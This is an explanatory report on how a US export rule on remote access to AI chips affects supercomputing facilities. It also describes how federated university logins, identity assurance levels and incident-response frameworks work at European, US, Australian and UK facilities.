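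### Universities, public facilities and individual researchers

The rule was written with commercial data centers in mind, and law firms have mostly explained it to chip suppliers, operators and their lenders. Its effect on academic computing has to be inferred from the wording and remains partly unclear.

The license requirement seems to cover public supercomputers outside the United States as data centers. It applies to data centers in any country, and none of the reported exceptions depends on who owns the machine or whether users pay. Isambard-AI and Alps both use Nvidia chips of the controlled type. If either gave a Chinese company access above the threshold, there is no obvious reason to treat it differently from a commercial cloud.

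The position of a Chinese university as the *user* is much less certain. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) summary refers to "companies headquartered in" restricted countries, and a public university is not a company in the ordinary sense. The October 2023 rule uses the broader word "entity", and BIS would arguably have used that word again if it had wanted to include universities.

Lawyers have not described the covered customers consistently. Jones Day describes them as "entities" located or headquartered in a restricted country, or owned or controlled by individuals or entities there. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) also says "entity". These may be loose paraphrases. But a rule meant to stop China from training advanced models would have an odd gap if a state university could rent what a private company could not.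 A cautious operator would probably ask BIS before renting 14% of its machine to a Chinese university.

Individual researchers are an easier case because the license requirement depends on where a company is headquartered and does not mention nationality. A British university does not become a restricted-country company because a Chinese doctoral student works on the university's own project, even if she logs in from Beijing during the holidays. A facility that refused her an account because of her passport would go beyond the rule and might break anti-discrimination law in its own country.

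The wording on customer checks makes this slightly less clear, because it refers to control by "persons located in" a restricted country, and in export law a person can be an individual. It might apply to a London start-up whose founder lives in Shanghai. Holland & Knight think the note may extend the idea of an ultimate parent from ownership to control. Even on that reading, the concern is who controls a customer, so ordinary membership of a project would not count.

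A university is more likely to come under the rule through joint research. If a European university trains a model with a Chinese technology company, it may be "participating in the training" of a model for that company, even though the university holds the allocation and all the accounts belong to its staff. The facility would need to know about the partner, which might be named in the project application but would not appear in a login.

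Models that anyone can download raise a further problem. The preamble includes customers that provide models *to* a restricted-country company. The Apertus team published its model openly, so a Chinese company can copy it without asking. Read literally, the preamble might cover this. That reading would affect most open model development on foreign machines above the threshold, which was probably not intended. US export rules generally do not control published software, but the controlled item here is the chip, so that principle does not settle the question.

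BIS could resolve much of this by defining "company" and adding a sentence on open publication. Facilities have until 19 January 2027 to ask for both.

### Whether BIS has the authority

For many years BIS told companies that renting out computing power was not an export. It said so in a January 2009 advisory opinion and confirmed it in 2014, according to Legal 500. BIS reasoned that the provider sends the user no "commodity, software, or technology" (quoted by WilmerHale). The user sends data and gets results back, while the chip stays where it is.

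The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would extend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind most US export controls, to remote use of controlled technology. According to the Carnegie Endowment, a 2024 version passed the House but stalled in the Senate. A revised bill passed the House in January 2026. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* lists two Republicans and two Democrats behind the Senate version. The bill had not become law when BIS issued its rule. Carnegie reports opposition from industry groups and from foreign governments wary of giving the US government such broad power over an international service.

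BIS had argued for the bill. WilmerHale infers that the agency apparently thought it needed a new statute, and questions whether it can now impose every part of the rule without one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), adds to the impression of disagreement inside the government. It says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for an agency to say about its own regulation.

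The best defense of the rule is that it still regulates hardware. Export law has long let BIS refuse a license because of what the buyer will do with an item, and renting the chips to a Chinese company can be seen as another prohibited use. Legal 500 takes the middle view that the rule narrows the old position but does not entirely overturn it.

This defense is convincing for a new sale, where a supplier ships chips to a data center that it knows will serve a Chinese company. It is less convincing when a data center changes customers, because BIS then has to treat the change as a transfer even though the chips stay in the same rack with the same owner. It is weakest for the 90-day deadline, which applies to operators that may not have shipped, sold or changed anything. The deadline therefore looks like the part of the rule most likely to be struck down in court. Passing the Remote Access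 Security Act would remove much of the doubt, but if the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced in the next one.

For now, companies must follow the rule whether or not its critics are right. A supplier that ignores it risks penalties, and few would want to rely on the critics' argument when selling a large order of chips.

### Laws that count training operations

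Other laws regulate the developer instead of the provider, and set their thresholds in FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this threshold or learning that it will. It may argue that its model should not be classified this way. Unless that argument succeeds, it must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

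California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, sets its training compute threshold at 10^26 operations, the same figure as in Biden's order, and includes later fine-tuning in the total.

A FLOP threshold measures the total computation used in training, while a TPP threshold measures how fast the chips can compute. Chips totaling exactly 12,000,000 TPP can perform about 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second at 16 bits. At 40% of that rate, a training run would need about 260 days to match the largest Apertus model, a little over a year to reach the EU's 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10^26. A customer can therefore exceed the export threshold without coming near the FLOP thresholds. Conversely, a developer from an unrestricted country could train the largest model in the world on rented foreign chips without triggering the remote-access control,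 provided that it did not do so for a company from a restricted country or supply such a company with models.

Biden's order also set a speed threshold, requiring companies to report any computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, about 133 times the November limit at 16 bits. The threshold was meant to identify the few sites where someone could train a leading model. The November limit is low enough to affect routine commercial customers and is workable mainly because it applies only to customers connected with certain countries.

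The AI Act places the reporting duty on the developer, which knows everything it trained, including work on several clouds or on its own chips, whereas each compute provider sees only the part that ran on its machines. However, this means the regulator depends on the developer to come forward. The Act does not require compute providers to identify customers or report their training runs, so the regulator has no independent record to check the developer's statement against.

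Even the largest Apertus model used only about two-thirds of the 10^25 FLOP that triggers the Act's presumption of systemic risk, and the Act exempts models that developers build and use solely for scientific research. Most academic training runs will therefore avoid the heavier duties. A facility that only supplies the machine has no duty under these provisions, even if a run crosses the threshold. CSCS's position with Apertus is different because it helped develop and release the model as well as hosting the training.

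## How one login works at many supercomputing facilities

A facility that had to account for its users would start with the information it receives when they log in, much of which comes from their universities. Universities and facilities in many countries have agreed on common formats and rules for this information, so a researcher can use one university account on several supercomputers.

### From the university's login page to the supercomputer

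Suppose that Clara, a physicist at a university in Vienna, has joined a project on a European supercomputer. When she chooses to log in on the facility's web portal, the portal sends her browser to MyAccessID, a login service for research computing. GÉANT, the association of Europe's national research networks, runs the service. Clara then picks her university from a list of organizations.

MyAccessID then sends the university a signed request through Clara's browser, using a standard called SAML (Security Assertion Markup Language). The university's identity provider checks that the request comes from a service it recognizes. Clara then types her password on the university's own page and, if the university requires it, confirms the login on her phone. *Securing HPC using Federated Authentication* (Prout, Arcand and colleagues, 2019) describes the same SAML exchange at an MIT supercomputing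 center.

The identity provider now issues an assertion, a signed message that identifies the logged-in user to a service. It contains a few details about Clara, called attributes, such as her name and email address. Her browser sends the assertion to MyAccessID, which checks the signature.

The facility never receives this assertion. MyAccessID prepares a second message, with a different identifier, from Clara's entry in its own account registry. She has to create that entry on her first visit by accepting the terms of use and verifying her email address.

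For this last step, proxies (services such as MyAccessID that connect universities to facilities) use OpenID Connect more often than SAML, according to NFCS Network+. With OpenID Connect, the facility receives a signed token containing Clara's identifier, and its server requests further details, such as her home organization, directly from MyAccessID.

Finally, the facility uses the identifier to find Clara's local account in its user database and checks which projects she belongs to. MyAccessID UK's *FAQ*, which answers questions from a December 2025 workshop, explains that MyAccessID handles only the login. The facility decides what she may do on the machine.

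The university therefore knows that Clara logged in to MyAccessID, but it doesn't need to know which supercomputer she was trying to reach. GÉANT can connect the university with the facility but never receives her password. The login gives the facility only the details that MyAccessID passes on. If the facility suspects misuse, it can block her account and raise the matter with MyAccessID or her university.

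### How universities and services recognize each other

To check a signature, the recipient needs the sender's public key, a long number that the sender publishes for this purpose, and must be sure the key is genuine. Thousands of universities and services could not practically exchange keys one by one, so national federations distribute the keys for them. Each member sends the federation its name, web addresses and public keys. The federation combines these entries in one file, signs it and publishes regular updates. A new member installs the federation's key once and can then verify every later version of the file.

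eduGAIN, which GÉANT has run as a service since April 2011, exchanges these entries between national federations. A university in Austria can therefore log a user in to a service registered in Finland without a separate agreement between the two. Vaghetti (2025), in *eduGAIN Update*, counted 83 federations, 6,184 identity providers and 3,898 services on 3 December 2025. GÉANT's *eduGAIN*, written for the service's 15th year, puts the number of federations at 84. Coverage within a country can be nearly complete. According to NFCS Network+, over 95% of UK higher education institutions belong to the national federation.

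eduGAIN only helps the organizations find and recognize each other, and Clara's login does not pass through it. Her university's presence in eduGAIN does not guarantee that the login will work. GÉANT says MyAccessID is open to users from more than 5,000 identity providers, but warns that a login may fail even if the university is listed, most probably because the university does not release the necessary information.

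### What the university releases about its users

Prout and colleagues ran into this problem when they opened their center to users from several universities. Out of concern for users' privacy, many identity providers ignored the center's request for attributes and confirmed only that someone from the university had logged in. That is enough for a publisher to open a journal article, but a supercomputing center needs to know who the user is to open the right account.

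InCommon, the US research and education federation, created the Research and Scholarship category in response, as a label for services that support research or scholarship. Participating universities release a standard set of attributes to every service with the label. REFEDS, an international group of federations, now manages the category, and its *Research and Scholarship Entity Category* (2016) is the current version.

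REFEDS prescribes a minimum set of a name, an email address and a university username. If the university might later reassign the username, it must add an identifier that it never reuses. The minimum does not include affiliation, such as student or staff, but GÉANT asks universities to send it to MyAccessID because many services use it to decide whom to admit.

With invented values, the details in Clara's two messages might look like this:

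| Detail | From the university to MyAccessID | From MyAccessID to the facility |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Clara Gruber | Clara Gruber |
| Email | clara.gruber@uni.example | clara.gruber@uni.example |
| Identifier | cgruber@uni.example | 7f3a09e41c82@myaccessid.org |
| Affiliation | faculty@uni.example | faculty@uni.example |
| Home organization | uni.example | uni.example |
| Identity assurance | medium | medium |

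The assurance level indicates how carefully someone checked that the account belongs to the real Clara. The other rows also need careful reading, because under GÉANT's specification for MyAccessID, the facility receives the name and email address the user entered at registration, and both can change. Users of LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland, can edit the email address on the registration form, according to its documentation, although its terms of use require an institutional one.

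The affiliation has a stronger basis. To appear as "faculty" or "member", Clara must log in through her university or have a designated person there assign the value. Someone who can only show that they control a university email address gets the weaker value "affiliate". But "member" covers students as well as staff, so it does not show whether the user is a professor or a first-year undergraduate. Affiliation and home organization are also optional in the data MyAccessID passes on, so a facility may receive neither.

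When Prout and colleagues wrote in 2019, only about a third of InCommon's identity providers took part in the Research and Scholarship category. REFEDS published revised categories in 2023 for anonymous, pseudonymous and personalized access, and InCommon encourages its members to use them. But MyAccessID UK reported in December 2025 that many British universities still released only an opaque identifier or no consistent set of attributes.

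### Why there is a proxy in the middle

When a university withheld its users' details, Prout and colleagues had to ask it for an exception. This never took more than a few days, and the university then released the details for all its users. But every other facility that connected directly to the same university might have had to make the same request.

A proxy can do much of this work once for all the facilities connected to it. It checks whether the attributes are complete, puts them in a common format and gives each facility a single connection to maintain. This is the central idea of the AARC Blueprint Architecture, a design for research login systems. The design is named after a series of European projects called Authentication and Authorisation for Research Collaborations.

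The blueprint is a set of patterns for others to build on, not software, and it allows more than one proxy. For example, an international research collaboration might run one to manage its members, while the operator of a group of computing services runs another that accepts logins from the first. In GÉANT's description, services connect only to the operator's proxy. AARC's *Final Blueprint Architectures version 2025* updates the 2019 design and remains compatible with systems built to it. The latest AARC project and its funding ended as planned in February 2026, according to GÉANT's *AARC TREE project concludes ushering new chapter for AAI interoperability* (2026).

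MyAccessID is a European service that implements part of this design. NFCS Network+ notes that it cannot create or manage groups, and partly for this reason prefers a separate proxy for a British national compute service. A facility that uses MyAccessID therefore has to track project members in another system.

The arrangement also concentrates risk. An outage at MyAccessID could stop logins at many facilities at once, and an attacker who took control of it might be able to impersonate their users.

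### Changing jobs and working for two employers

A university login is normally tied to a job or a course of study, and NFCS Network+ notes that the identity changes when the user changes employer. If a facility identified Clara's account by cgruber@uni.example, she would lose access to it when she moved to a university in Prague. If the university in Vienna then gave her old username to a new employee, that employee might be able to open her files. GÉANT's *Attributes Requested From IdPs in eduGAIN* accepts a university username as an identifier only with some assurance that the university will not reassign it.

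MyAccessID's own identifier is meant to outlast such changes. It is a string of letters and digits that never changes, is the same at every connected service and contains no information about Clara or her employer. Two facilities that compared records could therefore recognize her as the same user, even if her name or email address had changed.

Clara has to link her new login to her old one to keep the identifier when she moves. The steps are in *MyAccessID account linking*, from Puhuri, a Nordic system for managing supercomputer allocations. She logs in to her MyAccessID profile through Vienna, chooses to link a new account and logs in through Prague. Either university's login then leads to the same identifier. Her profile lists each linked login and when she last used it, and she can delete the one from Vienna.

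She needs to do this while the Vienna account still works. Otherwise, the Prague login may look like a new user's, and she will need help to recover the old identity. EGI's *Linking Identities*, the guide to another European research login, warns that the system treats each unlinked login as a different person, who may not have the first one's projects and roles.

Matching email addresses does not always prevent duplicates. LUMI warns users who already have an account with CSC, the Finnish center that hosts it, to register with exactly the same address. Otherwise, they end up with two LUMI accounts, and their jobs may appear under two users.

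If Clara keeps a part-time post in Vienna while working in Prague, MyAccessID can send both affiliations. GÉANT's specification gives the example of a user who is faculty at the University of Helsinki and also a member of a bioinformatics institute. These affiliations do not show which employer a project is for.

It also doesn't necessarily show that she still works at both. MyAccessID asks users to refresh each affiliation every 12 months, so an old one could remain for most of a year after she left. The MIT center's direct connection is stricter, because users lose access when their university closes their account. But both methods check the user when she logs in, and a training run can continue for weeks afterward. NFCS Network+ wants facilities to be able to look up a user's current details at any time, because her jobs and files remain on the machine after she logs out.

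### Logging in from a terminal

Researchers often control a supercomputer by typing commands in a terminal. They connect through SSH, a protocol older than federated login that does not use web pages. Traditionally, a user creates a pair of digital keys, keeps one private and places the other on the supercomputer. GÉANT observes that users find these keys hard to replace and end up using them permanently. Such a key could keep working after the user leaves her university, unless the facility removes it or closes her account.

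MyAccessID offers a temporary certificate instead. When Clara starts an SSH connection, her terminal shows a link or a QR code. She opens it on her phone and logs in through MyAccessID with a second factor, such as a code from an app. Her terminal then receives a token and sends it to a certificate authority, a service that issues signed credentials. The authority confirms Clara's identity with MyAccessID and returns the certificate, which contains her identifier. The supercomputer checks the signature and expiry time, then matches the identifier to her local account.

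The certificate's signature matters as much here as the university's signature does on the web. WAYF, Denmark's identity federation, helped develop the software and says the signing keys are stored in a dedicated hardware device. Once the certificate expires, Clara cannot open a new connection, but the expiry does not stop a job she has already started.

### Joining up Europe's supercomputers

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and participating countries buy and share supercomputers, has made MyAccessID the basis of a common login. EuroHPC JU's *First release of the EuroHPC Federation Platform to streamline access* (2026) announced the launch on 15 April 2026. By then EuroHPC had procured 12 supercomputers, but not all of them were connected.

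*The EuroHPC Federation Platform (EFP)* (Lanzanova, 2026) describes how staff previously transferred each approved project to the machines by hand. Users then registered separately at every machine and had different credentials for each. The new platform transfers approved projects automatically, and users register once.

EuroHPC is introducing the platform gradually, starting with new projects and allocations, so older projects can still use the previous arrangements. LUMI manages EuroHPC projects in the new portal only if the researchers applied on or after 15 April 2026. *The EuroHPC Federation Platform (and link with EOSC AAI)* (Öster, 2025) scheduled AI Factories, EuroHPC's centers for AI developers, to be added in a second release at the end of 2026.

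A common login does not replace local accounts. At IT4Innovations, a Czech supercomputing center, users verify their identity with a passport and then link their platform account to a local one. According to IT4Innovations' *EFP Account*, the center can create a new local account or, if it finds a matching email address, connect an existing one.

Start-ups and other companies can apply to use EuroHPC machines, but their employees often have no university login. Puhuri's *MyAccessID account registration* lists a national electronic ID and an eduID Sweden account as alternatives. In the UK, MyAccessID is the main login for the research supercomputers Isambard-AI and Dawn, but MyAccessID UK said in December 2025 that it could not yet support industry users whose organization had no identity provider. *Exploring the governance requirements for enabling UK DRIs to adopt MyAccessID* (Tom, Izzeldin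 and Aggarwal, 2025) describes a plan to test ways of adding government, business and research-institute identities.

### How the United States does it

American universities use similar technology. More than 1,000 organizations belonged to InCommon in 2019, and its members can reach services abroad through eduGAIN. NCSA, a supercomputing center at the University of Illinois, operates CILogon, the closest American counterpart to MyAccessID. CILogon accepts campus logins and presents them to research services through OpenID Connect. It began operating in 2010 and added eduGAIN in 2016. Internet2, the organization behind InCommon, describes CILogon as an implementation of the AARC blueprint.

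ACCESS, a national program that gives researchers time on US supercomputers, runs its own identity provider for users whose institution does not offer one. Those users log in with an ACCESS account and a second factor.

The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC), a Department of Energy facility in California, has moved more slowly. It began a pilot on 29 November 2021 with staff of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), which operates the center. Over 300 Berkeley Lab users signed up within six weeks, according to *LBNL Superfacility Project Report* (Bard, Snavely and colleagues, 2022). In *NERSC Federated Identity Rollout*, Hartman-Baker (2021) expected that more than two-thirds of NERSC's users would soon be able to log in through their own institutions.

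NERSC later extended the service to most of the department's national laboratories, but according to NERSC's *Federated Identity*, it was still limited to Department of Energy institutions in July 2026. Universities are to follow in a third phase. They will have to belong to InCommon, support the Research and Scholarship category and take part in Sirtfi, a framework that commits organizations to cooperate on security incidents.

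Users were interested in federated login, but NERSC was cautious. Bard and colleagues explain that federated login makes a facility depend on other organizations' security, and that NERSC studied the risks before deciding whom to admit. If a user's home institution does not confirm that the user logged in with a second factor, NERSC asks for its own one-time code.

NERSC also gives federated login a smaller role than EuroHPC does. A user must log in to an existing NERSC account before linking a home identity, which then gives her another way into the same account, with the same files, projects and permissions. A user who changes employer can link the new institution if it is eligible. Her NERSC username and password still work either way, so losing her old employer's login does not end her access to the machine.

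## How well a federated identity is verified

When Clara, the physicist in Vienna, logged in, the facility learned that her identity assurance was "medium". This value covers only how carefully her university checked who she was when it gave her the account. It does not cover whether Clara herself typed the password this morning, or whether she still works in Vienna. A university can be strict about one of these checks and lax about another, so a facility needs separate information about each.

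REFEDS (2023) built version 2.0 of its Assurance Framework around this separation. A university can send separate values for how it checked a user's identity, whether her identifier belongs to her alone, and how up to date her affiliation is. The values come with each login and describe one person, so two colleagues can have different ones. REFEDS covers the strength of the login itself in separate profiles. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes a similar division in SP 800-63, its guidelines for government systems, now in their fourth revision.

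### What each level of identity check requires

REFEDS has three levels for the identity check, and NIST has three Identity Assurance Levels (IALs). NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* also grades a person's identity evidence as fair, strong or superior.

| Level | Evidence the person presents | What the organization checks |
|---|---|---|
| REFEDS low | None | The applicant is a human being and controls an email address, phone number or other contact |
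| REFEDS medium | A valid identity document or a recognized authority's written confirmation | The evidence looks genuine and seems to belong to the applicant |
| REFEDS high | As for medium | Any security features are genuine, and a trusted source confirms that the identity exists |
| IAL1 | One piece of evidence, at least fair | The evidence is genuine, the details match a reliable source, and the applicant owns the evidence |
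| IAL2 | Two pieces, at least one of them strong, or one superior piece | As for IAL1, with stricter proof of ownership |
| IAL3 | As for IAL2 | As for IAL2, but on site with a trained agent, who also takes a biometric sample |

The REFEDS requirements are stricter when someone applies online and no member of staff takes part. The medium level then also requires confirmation from a trusted source, and the high level requires comparing the applicant's face (or another biometric) with the identity document.

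One acceptable source at the high level is a person who has already passed the high check and vouches for the newcomer. InCommon points out that principal investigators can do this. Vouching suits research projects, where the investigator usually knows the new member. It would suit a customer check less well, because the person who wants the newcomer admitted would also be confirming that the newcomer exists.

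REFEDS has a further value, "local-enterprise", for universities that have not compared their procedures with these criteria. It means the university would trust the account with its own critical systems, such as payroll or student records. The facility then has to decide whether the university's check is also good enough for access to a supercomputer.

### Two users compared

Suppose Jonas, a visiting researcher, got his university account by entering his name in an online form and typing in a code the university emailed him. The university knows that someone controls the mailbox, but the name could be invented, so Jonas qualifies for the "low" level at most. An earlier version of the REFEDS framework illustrated that level with almost the same case, a self-asserted identity with a verified email address.

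Under NIST's current rules, this user does not meet even IAL1, which requires a piece of evidence and a government identifier. IAL1 was more lenient in the previous revision, and REFEDS notes that it met REFEDS's "low" level only if the organization also checked that the applicant was a person.

Leila showed her passport to the personnel office when the same university hired her. If the clerk only looked at the passport and compared the photo with her face, she qualifies for medium. For high, the clerk must also check a security feature, such as the hologram or the chip, and confirm with a trusted source that the identity exists. The university must keep a detail that uniquely identifies her, such as the passport number, and make sure that only she receives any password or device it issues for her.

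The NIST result also depends on how the office handled the passport. A passport with a chip can count as superior evidence, which is enough on its own for IAL2, but only if the office verifies the chip's digital signature. Otherwise it counts as strong at best, and Leila needs a second document. In either case, someone must establish that the passport is hers, for instance by comparing her face with the photo. If the clerk only looked at the passport and did not confirm its details with a reliable source, Leila does not even reach IAL1. So "we checked her passport" could mean medium or high on the REFEDS scale, and anything from below IAL1 to IAL2 on NIST's.

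The REFEDS and NIST scales do not match exactly. REFEDS treats an organization that meets IAL2 or IAL3 in NIST's third revision as meeting high, but it does not treat high as proof of either level. InCommon quotes someone named Tom, who describes high as requiring essential checks similar to IAL2's but being less prescriptive. Medium does not guarantee IAL1 in NIST's current revision, because under medium a clerk who sees a passport in person need not confirm its details with anyone.

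### Whether the right person logged in

The REFEDS multi-factor profile covers the login. A university that reports it states that the user combined at least two different kinds of proof, such as a password and a phone, and that a thief who got one would not automatically have the other. NIST again has three levels. The lowest accepts a single factor, the middle requires two, and the highest requires a cryptographic key that cannot be copied off the user's device.

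A strong login does not make up for a weak identity check. If Jonas logs in with a hardware key, the facility can be fairly sure that the same person keeps coming back, but it does not know who he is. If Leila uses only a password, the facility knows whose account it is but can be less sure that she is the one using it. REFEDS therefore advises services that need high identity assurance to require multi-factor login as well.

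### Whether the affiliation is still true

A university can promise that the affiliation it sends matches its records from within the last 31 days, or the last working day. The promise applies to a few terms, such as "student", "staff" and "faculty".

The 31 days start when the university updates its records, which may be well after the person leaves. If Leila's contract ends on 30 June but the personnel office enters this on 1 August, the university could report her as "staff" until 1 September without breaking its promise. Some universities also let people keep their status for a grace period after they leave, which REFEDS permits. The university doesn't have to close her account, as long as it corrects the affiliation.

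REFEDS bundles these values into two profiles. Cappuccino, for low-risk research, requires a unique identifier, a medium identity check, and an affiliation no more than 31 days behind the university's records. Espresso raises the identity check to high. Both profiles waive the affiliation requirement if the university does not send an affiliation, so even an Espresso login may not include one.

### The gap between checking and telling

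Most facilities cannot use these scales because universities rarely send the values. The designers of Isambard-AI ran into this problem. *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC Digital* (Alam, Woods and colleagues, 2024) lists as one of eduGAIN's main challenges that it lacks features for controlling assurance, since supercomputing centers may need strong identity checks.

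van Dijk, Kuba and colleagues (2025), in *eID assurance model suitability assessment*, call support for the REFEDS framework "poor" and say that few identity providers send assurance values, though they give no count. Counting them is difficult because the values are in each user's login message, not in the file of names and keys that federations publish. An outsider can read that file but would have to see real logins to learn which universities send which levels.

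A university may have checked a person's identity even when the values are missing. Van Dijk and colleagues say that European universities generally vet their employees properly, partly because labor law requires it, and that students submit official documents when they enroll. In the United States, Internet2's *RAF Implementation Guide* (2021) discusses how the forms employers use to verify a new employee's right to work can support a medium claim. But many identity systems are older than the framework and do not store the result of the check in a form they can send. Universities also see little need for the values because they seldom rely on outside identities.

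In a survey by InCommon (2015), 24 of 32 respondents said their institution was interested in implementing the assurance profiles that the American federation offered at the time, but 31 knew of no service that required them. GÉANT's description of MyAccessID still lists the assurance value as optional. If it became mandatory, many researchers with properly checked identities would be unable to log in.

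When no value arrives, the facility cannot distinguish Leila from Jonas. Van Dijk and colleagues say this in effect reduces the incoming identity to "junk" and forces research services to pay for their own checks. This matters for EuroHPC, whose machines, they say, need a higher standard of identity check because export controls limit eligibility to scientists from certain countries. Sending "high" would solve only part of the problem, because the value indicates how well the university checked Leila's passport, but the passport details, including her nationality, stay in the university's files.

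Facilities could ask users to prove their identity with a national electronic ID instead. Van Dijk and colleagues found that the share of people who have one ranges from over 90% in the Netherlands to about 22% in Germany. They also found gaps in the European network that connects the national systems. In summer 2025, Ireland and Hungary had no working connections to it. The EU's planned digital identity wallet should help, but Van Dijk and colleagues expected a first version only by 2027. Neither system covers researchers outside Europe or shows where someone works, so a facility would still need the university login to confirm a user's affiliation.

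### Australia's attempt to raise the level

In Australia, the federation itself is trying to close the gap. In October 2025, the Australian Access Federation (AAF, 2025) announced a project with the National Computational Infrastructure (NCI), which runs the Gadi supercomputer for researchers, government agencies and companies. The partners want to find out which identity assurance levels the federation can already provide, what universities would have to change to meet the REFEDS levels, and how stricter requirements would affect researchers. The announcement reports no findings.

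The reasons include protection against cyberattacks and foreign interference. AAF's *Secure access to Australia's supercomputing research infrastructure* adds that laws such as the Defence Trade Controls Act could bar certain groups from using these machines. It also describes a separate federated-access pilot with the Pawsey supercomputing center. NCI's order of work is sensible because requiring a level before knowing how many universities can supply it could lock out legitimate users. That order also suggests that a well-organized federation may not know how well its members check identities.

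### Stolen and shared logins

A careful identity check does not stop someone from stealing the account afterward. In May 2020, intruders used stolen SSH logins to break into supercomputers in several European countries. Britain's ARCHER service, CSCS in Switzerland and several German centers cut off outside users while they investigated, and ARCHER's users had to replace their passwords and keys. Some intruders used the machines to mine cryptocurrency.

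Researchers often have accounts at several centers and log in to one from another, so an intruder who finds a usable key on one machine may be able to move to another center. That center's records would show ordinary jobs by a known scientist. If the intruder trained a model instead of mining cryptocurrency, a customer check based on those records would identify the wrong person.

Multi-factor login prevents an attacker from getting in with a stolen password alone. It helps less if the facility also accepts permanent SSH keys without a second factor. AAF therefore lists storing and regularly replacing keys among the security problems of supercomputers, and some facilities now issue short-lived certificates. An attacker can also trick a user into approving a login or take over a session the user has already opened. Isambard's designers included a "kill switch" for such cases that can cut a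 flagged user's connection without waiting for the facility's own staff.

Account sharing is harder to prevent because the account holder cooperates. Leila could give a colleague her password and approve the prompt on her phone whenever he logs in. Every check would succeed, even at the highest level the university offers. REFEDS requires each unique identifier to represent a single person, but this rule covers how the university assigns identifiers and provides no way to detect two people using the same one. Sharing may be the more serious problem for a customer check, because a restricted user who cannot pass the check needs only the help of one project member who has passed it.

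The facility might notice logins from two distant places at once, or a biologist who suddenly starts training language models. Neither proves that someone is sharing an account, since people travel and change subjects. If an intruder or helper submitted jobs through Leila's own computer, the facility would not see logins from two places.

### What Sirtfi adds after an incident

A facility that suspects misuse needs the university's help. The Security Incident Response Trust Framework for Federated Identity, or Sirtfi, commits organizations to maintaining a security contact, responding to requests for help and being able to trace what an account did. GÉANT says MyAccessID must be able to identify each user uniquely because it supports Sirtfi.

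Suppose the facility sees strange jobs on Leila's account. It can block the account at once, but if a thief has her university password, other facilities are also at risk. The university can reset the password and look for other suspicious logins. The university sees only the logins to MyAccessID, so it needs MyAccessID's records to learn which other facilities the thief reached. Without a known contact at each organization, this could take days, while the thief keeps running jobs elsewhere.

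Many universities have not signed up to Sirtfi. eduGAIN (2025) counted 6,194 identity providers in its system in October 2025, of which only 1,399 (22.6%) had declared Sirtfi and only 35.0% listed a security contact. The American, Spanish and Dutch federations accounted for two-thirds of the declarations, and only about 9% of identity providers elsewhere had made one. In Australia 38 of 39 had, but in the UK, where Isambard-AI relies on university logins, only 33 of 694 had.

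These figures count a small college the same as a large research university, so the share of supercomputer users covered may be higher. A university that hasn't declared Sirtfi might also still respond to a call for help. In Germany, 98.1% of identity providers list a security contact, though only 15.7% declare Sirtfi. Universities make the declaration themselves, and it shows a commitment to respond but doesn't show how well they would do so.

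eduGAIN may introduce stricter rules. *eduGAIN Policy and Compliance Update* (Kremers, 2025) presented the October figures ahead of a working group on new mandatory requirements for privacy, security and assurance. Mandatory assurance values would give facilities the information that most universities now leave out, but would not reveal that a verified user had lent someone else her account.

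## From application to login on the UK's AI supercomputers

The UK combines university logins, project approval and usage accounting in one system for its AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of publicly funded AI supercomputers. AIRR launched in July 2025 with Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, and the government's page *AI Research Resource* now also lists Zenith, a newer Cambridge machine. AIRR is free for researchers, small businesses and public bodies, according to DSIT's *AIRR Heterogeneous Supercomputer Host Site Selection* (2026).

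The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) allocates most of the time on Isambard-AI, and the University of Bristol has a 5% share, according to *The Isambards* (Williams, 2025). Guidance from September 2026 names a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade in DSIT's place. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, runs many of the competitions for time. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS), part of the university, operates the machine. According to BriCS's *Applying for Access*, the center may not award time from outside bodies' shares or extend their projects, so it mostly does not choose the machine's users.

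### The five stages

*AIRRPORT* (Alam, 2026) describes the system that connects these organizations. The allocator judges applications, the capacity owner controls the machine time, and the service provider runs the machine. For most of Isambard-AI, DSIT and UKRI fill the first two roles, and BriCS fills the third.

| Stage | What happens | Auditable step |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The allocator opens a call, and the applicant supplies information for compliance checks | None marked |
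| Assessment | The allocator assesses the proposal and checks compliance | None marked |
| Award | The capacity owner approves compliance | The approval |
| Access | The service provider sets terms and controls access | The access terms |
| Accounting | The service provider logs use, and the capacity owner can audit on demand | Logging and data access |

The service provider also carries out its own reviews during the process, but Alam does not specify what they cover. An auditable step leaves a record that someone can examine later, which helps if a check turns out to have been wrong. Alam reports no audit results.

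The compliance workflow for compute was in operation by February 2026, but a stricter version for sensitive data was still in progress. Under the stricter version, the data's controller would approve access and review it periodically. Alam's workflow for ordinary compute has no such periodic review.

By then the application portal alone had handled about 900 projects and 2,000 users since the July launch, or more than 250 new users a month. AIRRPORT aims to take a researcher from idea to access in days or weeks, and UKRI promises "a minimum amount of friction" on its Rapid Access route for start-ups and other small companies. These goals leave little time to investigate each user in depth.

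### What applicants have to disclose

Suppose Maya, a lecturer in Leeds, wants to train a language model for materials science. Her team includes Ravi, a doctoral student, and Owen, an engineer at a small company. She applies through the AIRR portal, logging in with her university account via MyAccessID. If her university did not support this, she could register an email address and enter a one-time code instead. UKRI's *AIRR Portal* states only a preference for an organizational address, so she could apply with a personal one.

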